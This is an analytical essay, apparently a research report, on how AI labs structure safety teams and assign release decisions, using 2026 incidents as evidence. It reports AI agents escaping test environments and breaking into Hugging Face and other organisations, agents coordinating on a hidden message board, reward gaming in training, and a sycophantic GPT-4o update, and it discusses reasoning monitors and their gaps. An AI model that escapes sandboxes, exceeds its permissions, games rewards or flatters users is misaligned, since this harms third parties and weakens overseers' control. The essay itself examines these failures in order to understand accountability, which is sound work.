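OpenAI denied part of the Financial Times report. A spokesperson told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety." TNW added the denial to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) on 18 August. At that time, the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

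In both accounts, different senior people lead the work on different subjects, but the accounts differ on whether those people still form a Preparedness team. OpenAI's spokesperson did not name an overall head of the team. Dylan Scandinaro, who had taken that job in February, stayed at the company to work on the implications of self-improving AI, according to TNW.

TNW went further and wrote that people "inside the teams shipping the product" now made the judgment about dangerous capabilities. Neither account establishes this. If the subject leaders report to Jain, they belong to the safety organisation, and their findings pass through her and then Glaese.

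TNW also argued that a named team used to be responsible for the judgment and that outsiders could hold that team to account afterwards. But the 2025 Preparedness Framework gave that judgment to SAG, not to the Preparedness team. Splitting the team could still affect what SAG learns. A specialist in hacking and a specialist in self-improvement might each find a model acceptable without anyone asking what it could do with both abilities together. TNW acknowledged that people can also file warnings with a central team and then forget them.

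The team had also gone without stable leadership for two years. In 2024, OpenAI moved the team's first head, Aleksander Madry, to work on AI reasoning, Fortune (2025) reported. Weng and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela then oversaw the work until Weng left the company and Candela changed jobs, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). In April 2025, Candela said he had become an intern on a healthcare team. A spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that OpenAI had consolidated "all governance" under SAG, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal. Preparedness then had no permanent head until Scandinaro arrived in February 2026.

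OpenAI still applied the framework while the top Preparedness job was vacant, even when the finding was inconvenient. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent as its first model with High biological and chemical capability, and added safeguards before releasing it. Agarwal's departure may matter more than the argument over the word "disbanded". Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that she left in July 2026 and describes her as a former leader of safety teams. It is unclear whether she was still chairing SAG at the time.

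### The Astra pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 7 August, within a month of the merger, OpenAI determined that Astra, its most important model, might have Critical cyber capability. It had already paused some work after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that by mid-August OpenAI had held back its largest planned run and stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. It also kept many of Astra's training and testing jobs paused until engineers had moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI said that meeting the new security standards had caused significant costs and delays to its research.

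The company therefore stopped valuable work while its safety teams reported through research, but it did so under heavy outside pressure. On 25 July Fortune (2026) reported that AI safety experts thought OpenAI might already have passed the point at which its own framework called for a halt. House Democrats had written to demand answers, according to TNW. OpenAI has not said who made the August decision, so outsiders can't tell whether Jain and Glaese persuaded a reluctant leadership or the leadership would have stopped the work without them. The pause was also fairly short. AFP reported that OpenAI began rolling out Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the finding.

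OpenAI introduced a rule that could outlast the crisis. When monitoring suggests that a model has probably broken a critical security boundary, safety, security and research staff receive an alert and are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. An engineer no longer has to prove that something is wrong before the run is stopped. The rule's weakness is that three groups receive the alert, and each could wait for another to act, as the students in Darley and Latané's experiments did. OpenAI could easily improve the rule by naming one person to pause the activity.

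The second decision is better evidence that the merged structure can work. On 28 September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. People found and reported this flaw before release, and someone with enough power acted on it. OpenAI confirmed in November that it was holding the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

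Even so, OpenAI's leaders had strong reasons to be careful by then. An agent had got around internet restrictions during training on 20 September, and the company had paused other work with its most capable models. A chief executive who had just announced such a pause would find it hard to launch a model that had failed a similar test, so the decision doesn't show what he would do without a recent incident.

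OpenAI had also delayed a release before the merger. In July 2025, with no comparable incident in the news, Sam Altman postponed the company's open-weight model for extra safety tests, and it came out the following month. OpenAI has therefore voluntarily delayed at least one release before the reorganisation and at least one after it, but nobody outside the company knows how many delays safety staff asked for and didn't get.

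### Google, Meta and Anthropic

In April 2023 Google combined Google Brain with DeepMind, the London laboratory it had bought in 2014, to form Google DeepMind under Demis Hassabis. A year later Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, announced that responsible-AI teams working on models would move from Google Research to Google DeepMind, to be closer to where the company builds the models. He moved other responsibility teams to a central trust and safety department. In October 2024 he moved the team behind the Gemini app into Google DeepMind.

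Google embedded some specialists and centralised others in the same reorganisation, so classifying it as simply "merged" or "separate" would be wrong. Google DeepMind also has a Responsibility and Safety Council, whose chairs have included its chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim. That gives safety reviewers a senior contact who doesn't run research, although Hassabis is still in charge of both the research and the council.

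Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, according to The Information. Most members joined the group building generative AI products, and others went to AI infrastructure. Meta said they would keep supporting responsible AI work across the company. The change is consistent with Chen's argument for moving specialists closer to development, but Meta moved most of the team into a product group, which is further than OpenAI says it has gone.

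In May 2025 NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments for updates to Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Previously, specialists usually had to approve an update before it reached users. Under the new process, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and, in most cases, immediately receive a decision and a list of requirements. The team would then check for itself that it had met them. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and would still use human experts for new and complex issues.

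This took the right to decide away from separate reviewers, which moving a team under a different manager doesn't necessarily do. It also makes the review depend heavily on what the builders think to write down. A questionnaire could easily have missed Kestrel's overnight feature. The NPR report was about product updates, though, and doesn't establish how Meta tests its most capable AI models.

Outsiders have much less of a before-and-after comparison at Anthropic, because its founders combined safety work with model research from the start. When Leike moved there from OpenAI in May 2024, TechCrunch reported that he would answer to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer. OpenAI has had a similar arrangement since July 2026. A 2025 Fortune profile placed Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, in the policy organisation under Jack Clark, another co-founder.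 Anthropic could therefore keep alignment researchers close to the people training models while some of its testers reported elsewhere.

These comparisons don't show which company's arrangement is better at catching dangerous behaviour, because the companies test different models in different ways and publish different amounts about what they find. Meta's changes also covered content and privacy risks on social networks, where a missed problem may have little in common with an AI agent breaking into another company's computers.

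### Changes since October 2026

In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reported that the company said they had broken policies on handling sensitive information and denied punishing them for raising concerns. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reported that Korbak said he believed the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor AI agents.

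The public evidence can't settle that disagreement, but it gives some information about the reporting line. Korbak said OpenAI's head of safety had told him the company no longer trusted him, and OpenAI defended the dismissals in "a note from our research leaders". The three researchers had already lost their jobs when they addressed their letter to the board, the SSC and SAG, which are outside the ordinary chain of managers.

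On 18 November OpenAI announced that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and again before external release. Requiring reviews at fixed points keeps a final check even when evaluators have worked with the builders throughout. OpenAI was less definite about who carries out the reviews, writing that its determinations "may be reviewed" with SAG and overseen by the SSC. This wording could mean a smaller role for SAG than in the 2025 framework, or it could reflect that the new reviews cover many more models and situations.

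OpenAI also split up its robotics unit in November. Researchers joined Chen's organisation, and specialists in applied robotics and hardware joined the Applied division under Greg Brockman, according to *OpenAI реорганизовала подразделение робототехники*, an article on the Russian trade site Sostav that cites Fortune. OpenAI seems to be breaking up specialised units in general, partly to cut costs and concentrate on its main products, which makes it less likely that hostility to safety work explains every change to the safety teams. But safety evaluators might need independence from the people building models, while robotics researchers don't.

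### Timing, departures and market pressure

The July merger came too late to explain the Hugging Face attack. Wired reported the merger on 10 July, and the attack began the next day. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escaped agents in the preceding weeks. Someone who compared only the months before and after July could blame the merger for an attack that grew out of earlier decisions, or credit it with caution that the attack had caused.

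OpenAI reorganises its safety teams so often that many events will happen soon after a reorganisation by coincidence. About 26 months passed between the end of Superalignment and the end of July 2026, and nearly 10 of those months fell within three months after one of the four changes. An incident on a randomly chosen day in that period would therefore have had more than a one-in-three chance of coming within three months after a change, even if reorganisations had no effect.

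Staff departures make the comparison even harder. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated in August 2024 that the number of OpenAI staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had fallen from about 30 to about 16 (Fortune, 2024). If safety research suffered that year, the loss of nearly half these staff could explain it, even if reporting lines had no effect. Kolter's figure of about 200 in 2026 doesn't show that OpenAI had made up the loss, because it covers a much broader range of work.

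It is also hard to tell whether people leave because of reorganisations or companies reorganise because people leave. Superalignment's two leaders had left by the time OpenAI dissolved it, and AGI Readiness closed when Brundage resigned. A company might reasonably break up a team that has nobody to lead it. But Heidecke left after a reorganisation, according to Zeff. People outside safety left too. TNW, citing Business Insider, reported that twelve executives had left OpenAI in 2026 by August.

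Meanwhile, the models were becoming more dangerous, which can make a worse safety process look better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company develops ten models a year and 5% of them are too dangerous to release. A process that catches 70% of the dangerous ones would stop about one model every three years. If the share of dangerous models rises to 40%, a process that catches only half of them would stop two a year. The company would seem much more careful, although it would be releasing half of its dangerous models instead of 30%. The Astra pause and the GPT-6.1 Astra decision could be examples of this, or the merger could really have helped.

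Commercial pressure was also growing before the merger. According to Obsolete, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Glaese took over the safety teams more than a year later. By the summer of 2026 OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* put the company's potential value at $1 trillion. A planned share sale makes both a late product and a public disaster more costly, so it could push managers towards either haste or caution.

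Competition limits what a company can achieve by reorganising its own staff. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI developers agree on common limits that none would cross until they could better understand and monitor their models (Asianet Newsable, *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*). Without such an agreement, a head of safety, whoever she reports to, cannot ask for a three-month delay without also asking the company to let its rivals get three months ahead.

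## What incident reports show about ownership

Companies and outside investigators sometimes publish accounts of what went wrong, often with dates. From these, outsiders can work out, at least roughly, who found the problem, whom they told and who could have acted, which they can't learn from an organisation chart. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all published such accounts since the start of 2025. In some of the failures they describe, nobody found the problem. In others, someone found it but the right person wasn't told, or was told and the company went ahead anyway.

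### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, some for deeply personal advice. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI's staff could tell that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

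OpenAI published two posts explaining the sycophancy in GPT‑4o. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed its own focus on short-term user feedback and didn't mention any doubts before the launch. The programmer Simon Willison called that post "relatively thin". He was much happier with the second, which he compared to a good post-mortem of a website outage (Willison, 2025). Without the second post, outsiders could easily have concluded that nobody noticed anything until the public did.

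The second post, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes several kinds of check. Automated tests covered mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users. Experienced staff spent time talking to the model, which OpenAI informally called "vibe checks". A small number of users also tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares reactions to two versions of a product. The automated test results generally looked good and the users seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

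The user test was probably a weaker check than it looked, because the update added training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI also uses such ratings to judge A/B tests. A model that has learned to win approval tends to do well on a test of approval, whether or not its answers are good for users. The expert testers applied a different standard, OpenAI's Model Spec, which discourages sycophancy.

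None of the tests a model had to pass before launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o, and some were researching related problems such as emotional reliance. Merging roles should get research into products without a slow handover, but this research wasn't yet part of the release process. The Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had updated ten days earlier, covers three kinds of capability, and flattery isn't one of them.

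Whoever made the decision knew about the testers' unease. OpenAI described the choice as whether to hold back an update with good test results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because users had reacted positively, and later called this "the wrong call". Under the formula for stopping a release, the testers partly found the problem, because they sensed that something was off but didn't identify it. They reported their concern, and the company didn't act on it.

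That decision was more defensible than it seems in hindsight. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how often its testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out fine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of every 100 updates are bad, and that testers feel uneasy about 8 of the 10 bad ones and 27 of the 90 good ones. An update that made them uneasy would then have a 23% chance of being bad (8 out of 35). That may be too low to justify cancelling the update, but it is easily high enough to justify spending another week finding out what bothers the testers.

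OpenAI then changed its launch rules. It promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as possible reasons to block one, even when the A/B results look good and the only evidence of a problem is someone's judgment. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the release process. These changes are improvements and would have strengthened the testers' position in April. But OpenAI didn't name who gives the approval or give testers the right to delay a launch. Its post also attributes the April decision to "we" throughout, so readers can't tell whether a product manager, a research lead or the chief executive overruled the testers.

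### Three warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for a way to pass the test. On 26 August, OpenAI published a long account, *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, and a shorter one, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Both are mainly about computers and models, but together they also give a partial record of what people at OpenAI knew and when.

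| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What they did | What OpenAI leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Not stated | Which team it was and whom it told |
| 27 June | After an automatic alert, on-call staff traced suspicious activity to a hacking evaluation and to a message board | Advised that the evaluation didn't have to stop | Whom they advised, and why |
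| 5–6 July | After a shared server failed, security staff found that agents had taken control of it | Took it offline, closed the known weaknesses and rebuilt it | Why nobody connected this with the earlier signs |
| 7 July | Nothing new | Restarted the hacking evaluations | Who approved the restart |
| 19–20 July | After another alert, staff linked the agents to the attack on Hugging Face | Stopped the evaluation and told Hugging Face | |

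TNW wrote that the breakout ran for months before anyone caught it. OpenAI's own record is in some ways worse, because staff caught parts of it three times before the attack on Hugging Face peaked on 11 July. One team saw the first signs more than six weeks before the peak.

The clearest failure was in reporting. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July security incident didn't know that the message board existed or understand why communication between the agents mattered. The May observation came from another team, so it might never have reached them. It is harder to explain why they didn't know about the June observation, because on-call response staff had identified a message board only eight days before the server incident, and those staff presumably worked for, or at least with, these leaders.

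The response also failed on 27 June, though OpenAI doesn't explain the on-call staff's reasoning. The activity may have looked normal to them, since agents in a hacking test are supposed to do things like probe a network. Or they may have been reluctant to stop a large evaluation and upset the researchers waiting for its results. OpenAI says that staff "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required", but it is unclear from this whether they could have stopped it themselves or had to persuade somebody else.

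By early July the lack of information was affecting decisions. The security staff treated the matter as a compromised server, repaired it competently and warned the software's supplier about the flaw. But they closed only the weaknesses they knew about. If their leaders had known that agents had been getting around internet restrictions since May, they would have had good reason to ask whether the agents would look for another way out. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

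When the facts did reach senior people, OpenAI moved faster. It blocked the evaluation on 20 July, the day staff made the connection with Hugging Face, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. This suggests that better reporting in June might have prevented the attack, but the evidence isn't strong. By 20 July Hugging Face had already told the public about the break-in, so OpenAI could no longer ignore the problem. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

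The July merger of the safety teams came too late to explain these missed warnings. It is less clear how far the older structure explains them. The record looks more like Conway's problem than a conflict of interest, because several groups each had some of the information and no reliable way to combine it. Someone who favours merged roles could argue that the security staff needed to work more closely with the researchers, while someone who favours separation could argue that OpenAI needed one independent office to which every warning had to go. OpenAI already had a shared job title and teams that borrowed people from each other within a day, but these evidently didn't get information about dangerous behaviour to the people who needed it.

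### Centralised response and a choice of words

OpenAI's remedy is closer to the single office. Its technical report sets out a new protocol for misaligned behaviour as part of "centralizing and strengthening" its incident response. The company explained that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit its existing categories of safety and security incidents, and that responding can require people from alignment, safety, security and model training. The protocol will specify how severe a sign of misalignment has to be before staff must escalate it, and which teams must then take part. It will also clarify who may pause or end an activity, isolate a system, notify the people affected and approve a restart.

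OpenAI has promised to clarify these decision rights, so they probably weren't clear before. The protocol should assign decisions like the two unexplained ones in the table, to let the evaluation continue on 27 June and to restart on 7 July. OpenAI hasn't published the names or positions of the people who will hold the rights, so outsiders will have trouble checking whether the protocol works.

OpenAI is also building a system to end an evaluation automatically if the people it alerts don't respond within a short time. This would partly fix the weakness in its 30-minute rule, because the evaluation would end even if each of the three groups left the alert to the others. It wouldn't help if all three responded and nobody made the decision.

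Another gap concerned who decides what to monitor. OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and used it on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI says it used what it learned from the incident to make the monitors better at spotting this sort of behaviour, and a monitor built in June would not have had those improvements.

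The two documents differ slightly on blame. In the technical report, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the summary it published the same day, it wrote that they "should have" and admitted that weaknesses in escalation contributed to the incident. OpenAI conceded only in the second wording that somebody had failed to meet a duty. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Fortune both quoted the first. The commentary *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* highlighted the summary's passage instead and called the late-May observation "a doozy".

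### What the outside investigators could look at

OpenAI also invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate the incident, separately from their summer review of its monitoring system. Three researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is valuable for its findings on what the agents did and what they wrote while doing it, but it contains almost nothing on who at OpenAI should have stopped the incident.

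OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, which left out the observation in May. Nearly all the records the researchers read dated from 7 July or later. The judgment of 27 June fell within the period, but the scope excluded OpenAI's investigation process and planned fixes, and the seven agreed questions were about the agents. METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and didn't check its claims. The security firm CrowdStrike helped OpenAI validate key findings, but the public record of who knew what inside the company comes almost entirely from OpenAI's own account.

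METR took no payment, though it accepted computing credits it valued at about $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but METR wrote that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR's staff also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They acknowledged that this affected some of their drafting and redaction choices, but they stood by their conclusions.

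Readers who commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the web forum LessWrong were harder on OpenAI than METR was. One objected that the investigators couldn't study activity before or after the chosen dates. Another wanted a neutral body with the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes. A third pointed out that OpenAI twice invited the researchers back when the first batches of data were inadequate, which a company intent on hiding everything wouldn't have done. The complaint about scope still seems right about ownership, because more data on the agents would not have shown who approved the restart.

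METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's investigation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the central questions would be what "motives" led the agents to misbehave and how training produced them. These are good questions about a model, but an investigator could answer both without asking why the on-call staff let the evaluation continue.

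### Anthropic and its contractor

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July 2026, reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during hacking tests. The tests ran in an environment belonging to Irregular, an outside contractor. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of what Anthropic called a "misunderstanding" between it and Irregular.

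Irregular provided the test environment, and Anthropic supplied the statement that it was sealed. Checking that statement would have prevented the incidents, but apparently neither company did so. Anthropic wrote that neither side knew about the open connection until late July, and that both could have reviewed the records more thoroughly. This is the problem of many hands with only two companies involved, which suggests that firms working under a contract can lose track of a duty even without large merged teams.

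Detection was the step that failed. The earliest incident happened in April, and Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, complained that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed them either. Anthropic described its review as proactive, which is fair in that nobody had accused it of anything, but the review depended on OpenAI's disclosure.

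The company then acted promptly. It stopped all its hacking evaluations on the day the review began, identified the three incidents the next day, and notified Irregular and the affected organisations the following Monday. Anthropic's staff took three months to notice signs of trouble but stopped the work within a day of noticing them, whereas OpenAI's staff had seen such signs for weeks without stopping the work for long.

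Anthropic wrote that, in keeping with a "blameless postmortem culture", it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Engineers write blameless post-mortems so that people will report mistakes without fearing punishment. Taking on the whole repair also avoids the sort of argument the two department heads had in the Kestrel case, but it doesn't explain how duties were originally divided. Anthropic hasn't published who, if anyone, was supposed to check the connection.

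Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) assigns safety duties to every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking. Evaluators should verify before each evaluation that the environment has no unintended internet access, confirm that the tasks are solvable, and monitor the models as they work. The duty to confirm that tasks are solvable is also relevant to the OpenAI case, because no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test behind the Hugging Face attack. Agents stuck on those tasks did most of the damage. Whoever owned the design of that test could have removed or repaired the broken tasks beforehand.

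The August post also contains some evidence about flexible roles. Starting in April, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, rotated some researchers into safeguards and security, and paused most new product features. A company whose engineers are used to changing jobs can presumably do this more easily, although a conventional firm can reassign people too. By early summer, most of the teams had met Anthropic's targets. The extra people strengthened the systems that someone had listed for improvement, but the company admitted that the effort had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

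Something similar seems to have happened with another group of outsiders. TNW's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to stop models from helping people build biological weapons weren't running on contractors' conversations. Anthropic disclosed the gap in August. Two lapses don't establish a pattern, but in both cases the safeguards Anthropic applied to customers didn't extend to work with contractors.

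Anthropic's description of the evaluation incidents also changed. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. By the end of August it no longer thought they were purely operational, and it named two alignment problems: the models had reasoned their way back to believing they were in a simulation, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added a deliberately misconfigured hacking task to its tests. The change in description matters for accountability because the contractor and the staff who manage it are mainly responsible for a misconfigured network, while the people who trained the model and those who tested it before release are responsible for its recklessness.

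### Grok and the unauthorised change

xAI's accounts concern its chatbot, Grok, which answers people publicly on the social network X. They differ from the others in that xAI blamed individuals. In February 2025 users found that Grok's standing instructions told it to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied on X that an employee who had come from OpenAI had made the change without asking anyone, and that the company had reversed it.

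On 14 May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. The next day, in a statement on X, xAI attributed this to an "unauthorized modification" of the bot's instructions at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The company said the change had bypassed its review process. It promised to publish Grok's instructions, add checks so that employees couldn't alter them without review, and set up a team to monitor the bot's answers around the clock.

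Even if both accounts are accurate, xAI still has much to explain. An employee who can change what a public chatbot tells people in the middle of the night can in practice make a release decision, whatever the written rules are. Recognised decision rights have little effect unless the software enforces them. xAI knew from the February episode that someone could change the instructions alone, so by May the more useful question was why this was still possible. xAI named neither employee, and neither account identified the manager responsible for controlling access.

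In the third episode, on 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI apologised a few days later and explained that an update to code surrounding the model, live for about 16 hours, had made the bot too ready to imitate extremist posts by X users. The update included an instruction not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. This time xAI didn't describe the change as unauthorised, which implies that it had gone through whatever process existed. xAI didn't say who had approved the update or what tests it had passed. In both May and July, the checks before release failed to prevent the problem, but users noticed it within hours.

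These episodes happened before Musk announced at the end of July 2025 that xAI was abolishing the distinction between researchers and engineers, so the announcement can't have caused them. But many people at the company may already have been working without that distinction.

### Why the incidents don't add up to a rate

Companies wrote nearly all of these accounts and chose what to publish and when. OpenAI has outside lawyers working on the Hugging Face incident and now faces a lawsuit from California, which gives it good reason not to name the person who approved a restart. Company accounts can also be accurate but incomplete, as when OpenAI's first post about GPT-4o left out the testers, whom it mentioned only in the second.

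The accounts are also a skewed sample, because problems caught before release seldom lead to public reports. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one company has 20 dangerous flaws a year and stops 18 of them, while another has 4 and stops 2. The first company stops 90% of its flaws and the second stops 50%, but each lets two through. If each notices and publishes one of those two, the public sees one incident at each company and can't tell which process works better. A third company that never searched its records would look better than either because it would have no incidents to report.

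Anthropic reported that it reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and that six of them, or about one in 23,500, led to the three incidents. This rate measures how often a test went badly wrong under Anthropic's arrangements, not how often its staff miss a danger. OpenAI hasn't published a comparable figure.

Anthropic has also described some problems that its staff caught earlier. In February 2026 they noticed that Mythos Preview, a model in training, was learning to game its rewards, and they discarded three days of training to undo it. In April the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month because staff were creating environments faster than reviewers could check them. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and opportunities to cheat, and returned them to use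 only after fixing them.

These cases are informative partly because they include failures of review. Anthropic asked the people who had built the environments to test and repair them, but it didn't rely on their judgment alone and required every repaired environment to pass a new certification. Human reviewers still sometimes dismissed a correct automatic warning as a false alarm, and the flawed environment stayed in training. Anthropic says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. It hasn't published how many correct warnings its reviewers dismissed, or whether those reviewers worked with the builders.

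## What insiders say in interviews, testimony and court filings

Companies' incident reports seldom name the person who made a decision, so outsiders also have to rely on people who were there. Some have talked to academics, others have testified under oath, and others have gone to reporters or posted their own accounts. Apart from the academic interviews, nearly all of this material concerns OpenAI, partly because Elon Musk's lawsuit forced its leaders to testify.

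### Interviews with "ethics owners"

In the late 2010s, technology companies were hiring people to deal with the ethics of their products. Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed some of these employees in Silicon Valley for *Owning Ethics* and called them "ethics owners". The ethics owners had to fit their work around three common beliefs: that talented engineers can solve ethical problems themselves, that most problems have a technical fix, and that a company can do only what the market allows. The first belief makes merged roles seem natural, since an outside reviewer seems unnecessary if the best people are already on the team.

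For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations on four continents about their work on responsible AI. The interviewees described what their organisations were doing and what they hoped the organisations would do. They commonly complained that nobody was accountable for this work, that incentives discouraged it, and that companies acted mainly in response to outside pressure.

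Ali, Christin and colleagues (*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, 2023) interviewed about 25 technology workers whose job was to bring AI ethics into product development. These workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around launches. They found ethics hard to express in the metrics that their companies rewarded, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory would predict. They also lost knowledge and useful relationships in frequent reorganisations. As a result, anyone who raised an ethical problem took a personal risk.

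The theories described earlier leave out the disruption caused by reorganising. An evaluator who joins a product team needs time to get to know its engineers, and she loses those contacts if the company moves her again a year later. OpenAI has reorganised its safety teams so often that its staff may have faced this disruption repeatedly, whichever arrangement was better.

For *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023), Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects. Many of them built one component of a larger system, and often thought that the questions in ethics guidelines were for somebody earlier or later in the chain. Merging roles could solve this problem, because an engineer who takes a feature from idea to launch can't so easily say that those questions are for somebody else, although her team probably still builds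 on a model that other people trained.

These studies are now mostly of historical interest. They predate fast mixed teams like the one that built Codex, and they dealt more with problems such as unfair predictions than with agents that escape from tests. Three of them also relied heavily on people who worked on ethics and would therefore notice the obstacles to it. A product manager might have described the same meetings differently. Still, separate groups of researchers kept hearing that the people responsible for ethics lacked the power to act on it, so OpenAI's later disputes probably did not come only from the personalities involved.

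### Two formal requests for delay

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, sued the company in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable goals. Several people who had made or reviewed release decisions testified at the trial in the spring of 2026.

One of them was Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC. In the autumn of 2025, he said the committee could ask to delay a model's release until certain safeguards were in place, Fortune (2025) reported. In May 2026, he testified that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, according to Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge. In the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain, Kolter added that on "many other times" the committee's questions or requests for data had also ended up delaying a model. He said nobody had pushed back.

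This is the best evidence that people outside OpenAI's management have slowed its releases. The informal delays may matter as much as the formal ones. Under the Preparedness Framework, leadership can go ahead without the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, so the group can't hold up a release by asking for more data, though the board's Safety and Security Committee apparently can.

Kolter didn't identify the models in the testimony that Not For Private Gain quotes, and his figures count a delay of two days the same as one of two months. The absence of pushback is also weak evidence because there were so few formal requests. If managers resisted a third of such requests, two in a row would still meet no resistance 44% of the time. The committee may also have asked only when it expected the company to agree. Kolter testified two months before OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese,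 so his testimony doesn't cover how the committee works with the merged organisation.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both of OpenAI's boards, testified that the business is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain objects that this ignores the nonprofit's duty to oversee the business. That reading is a little harsh, since a lawyer had asked Taylor whether the nonprofit had its own safety researchers, and he was explaining who does the work. But his answer supports the worry that the SSC depends on the company for its information.

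### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft used to share a Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review new models before release. Witnesses described two occasions when someone bypassed the board or tried to.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team until 2024, testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the board had evaluated it. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she conceded that the model wasn't a huge risk in itself, but said OpenAI needed to set strong precedents before its models became more powerful.

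In 2024 a Microsoft spokesman initially told The New York Times that the Indian tests hadn't used any OpenAI models. After the newspaper published its article, he said that a small test had included results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4.

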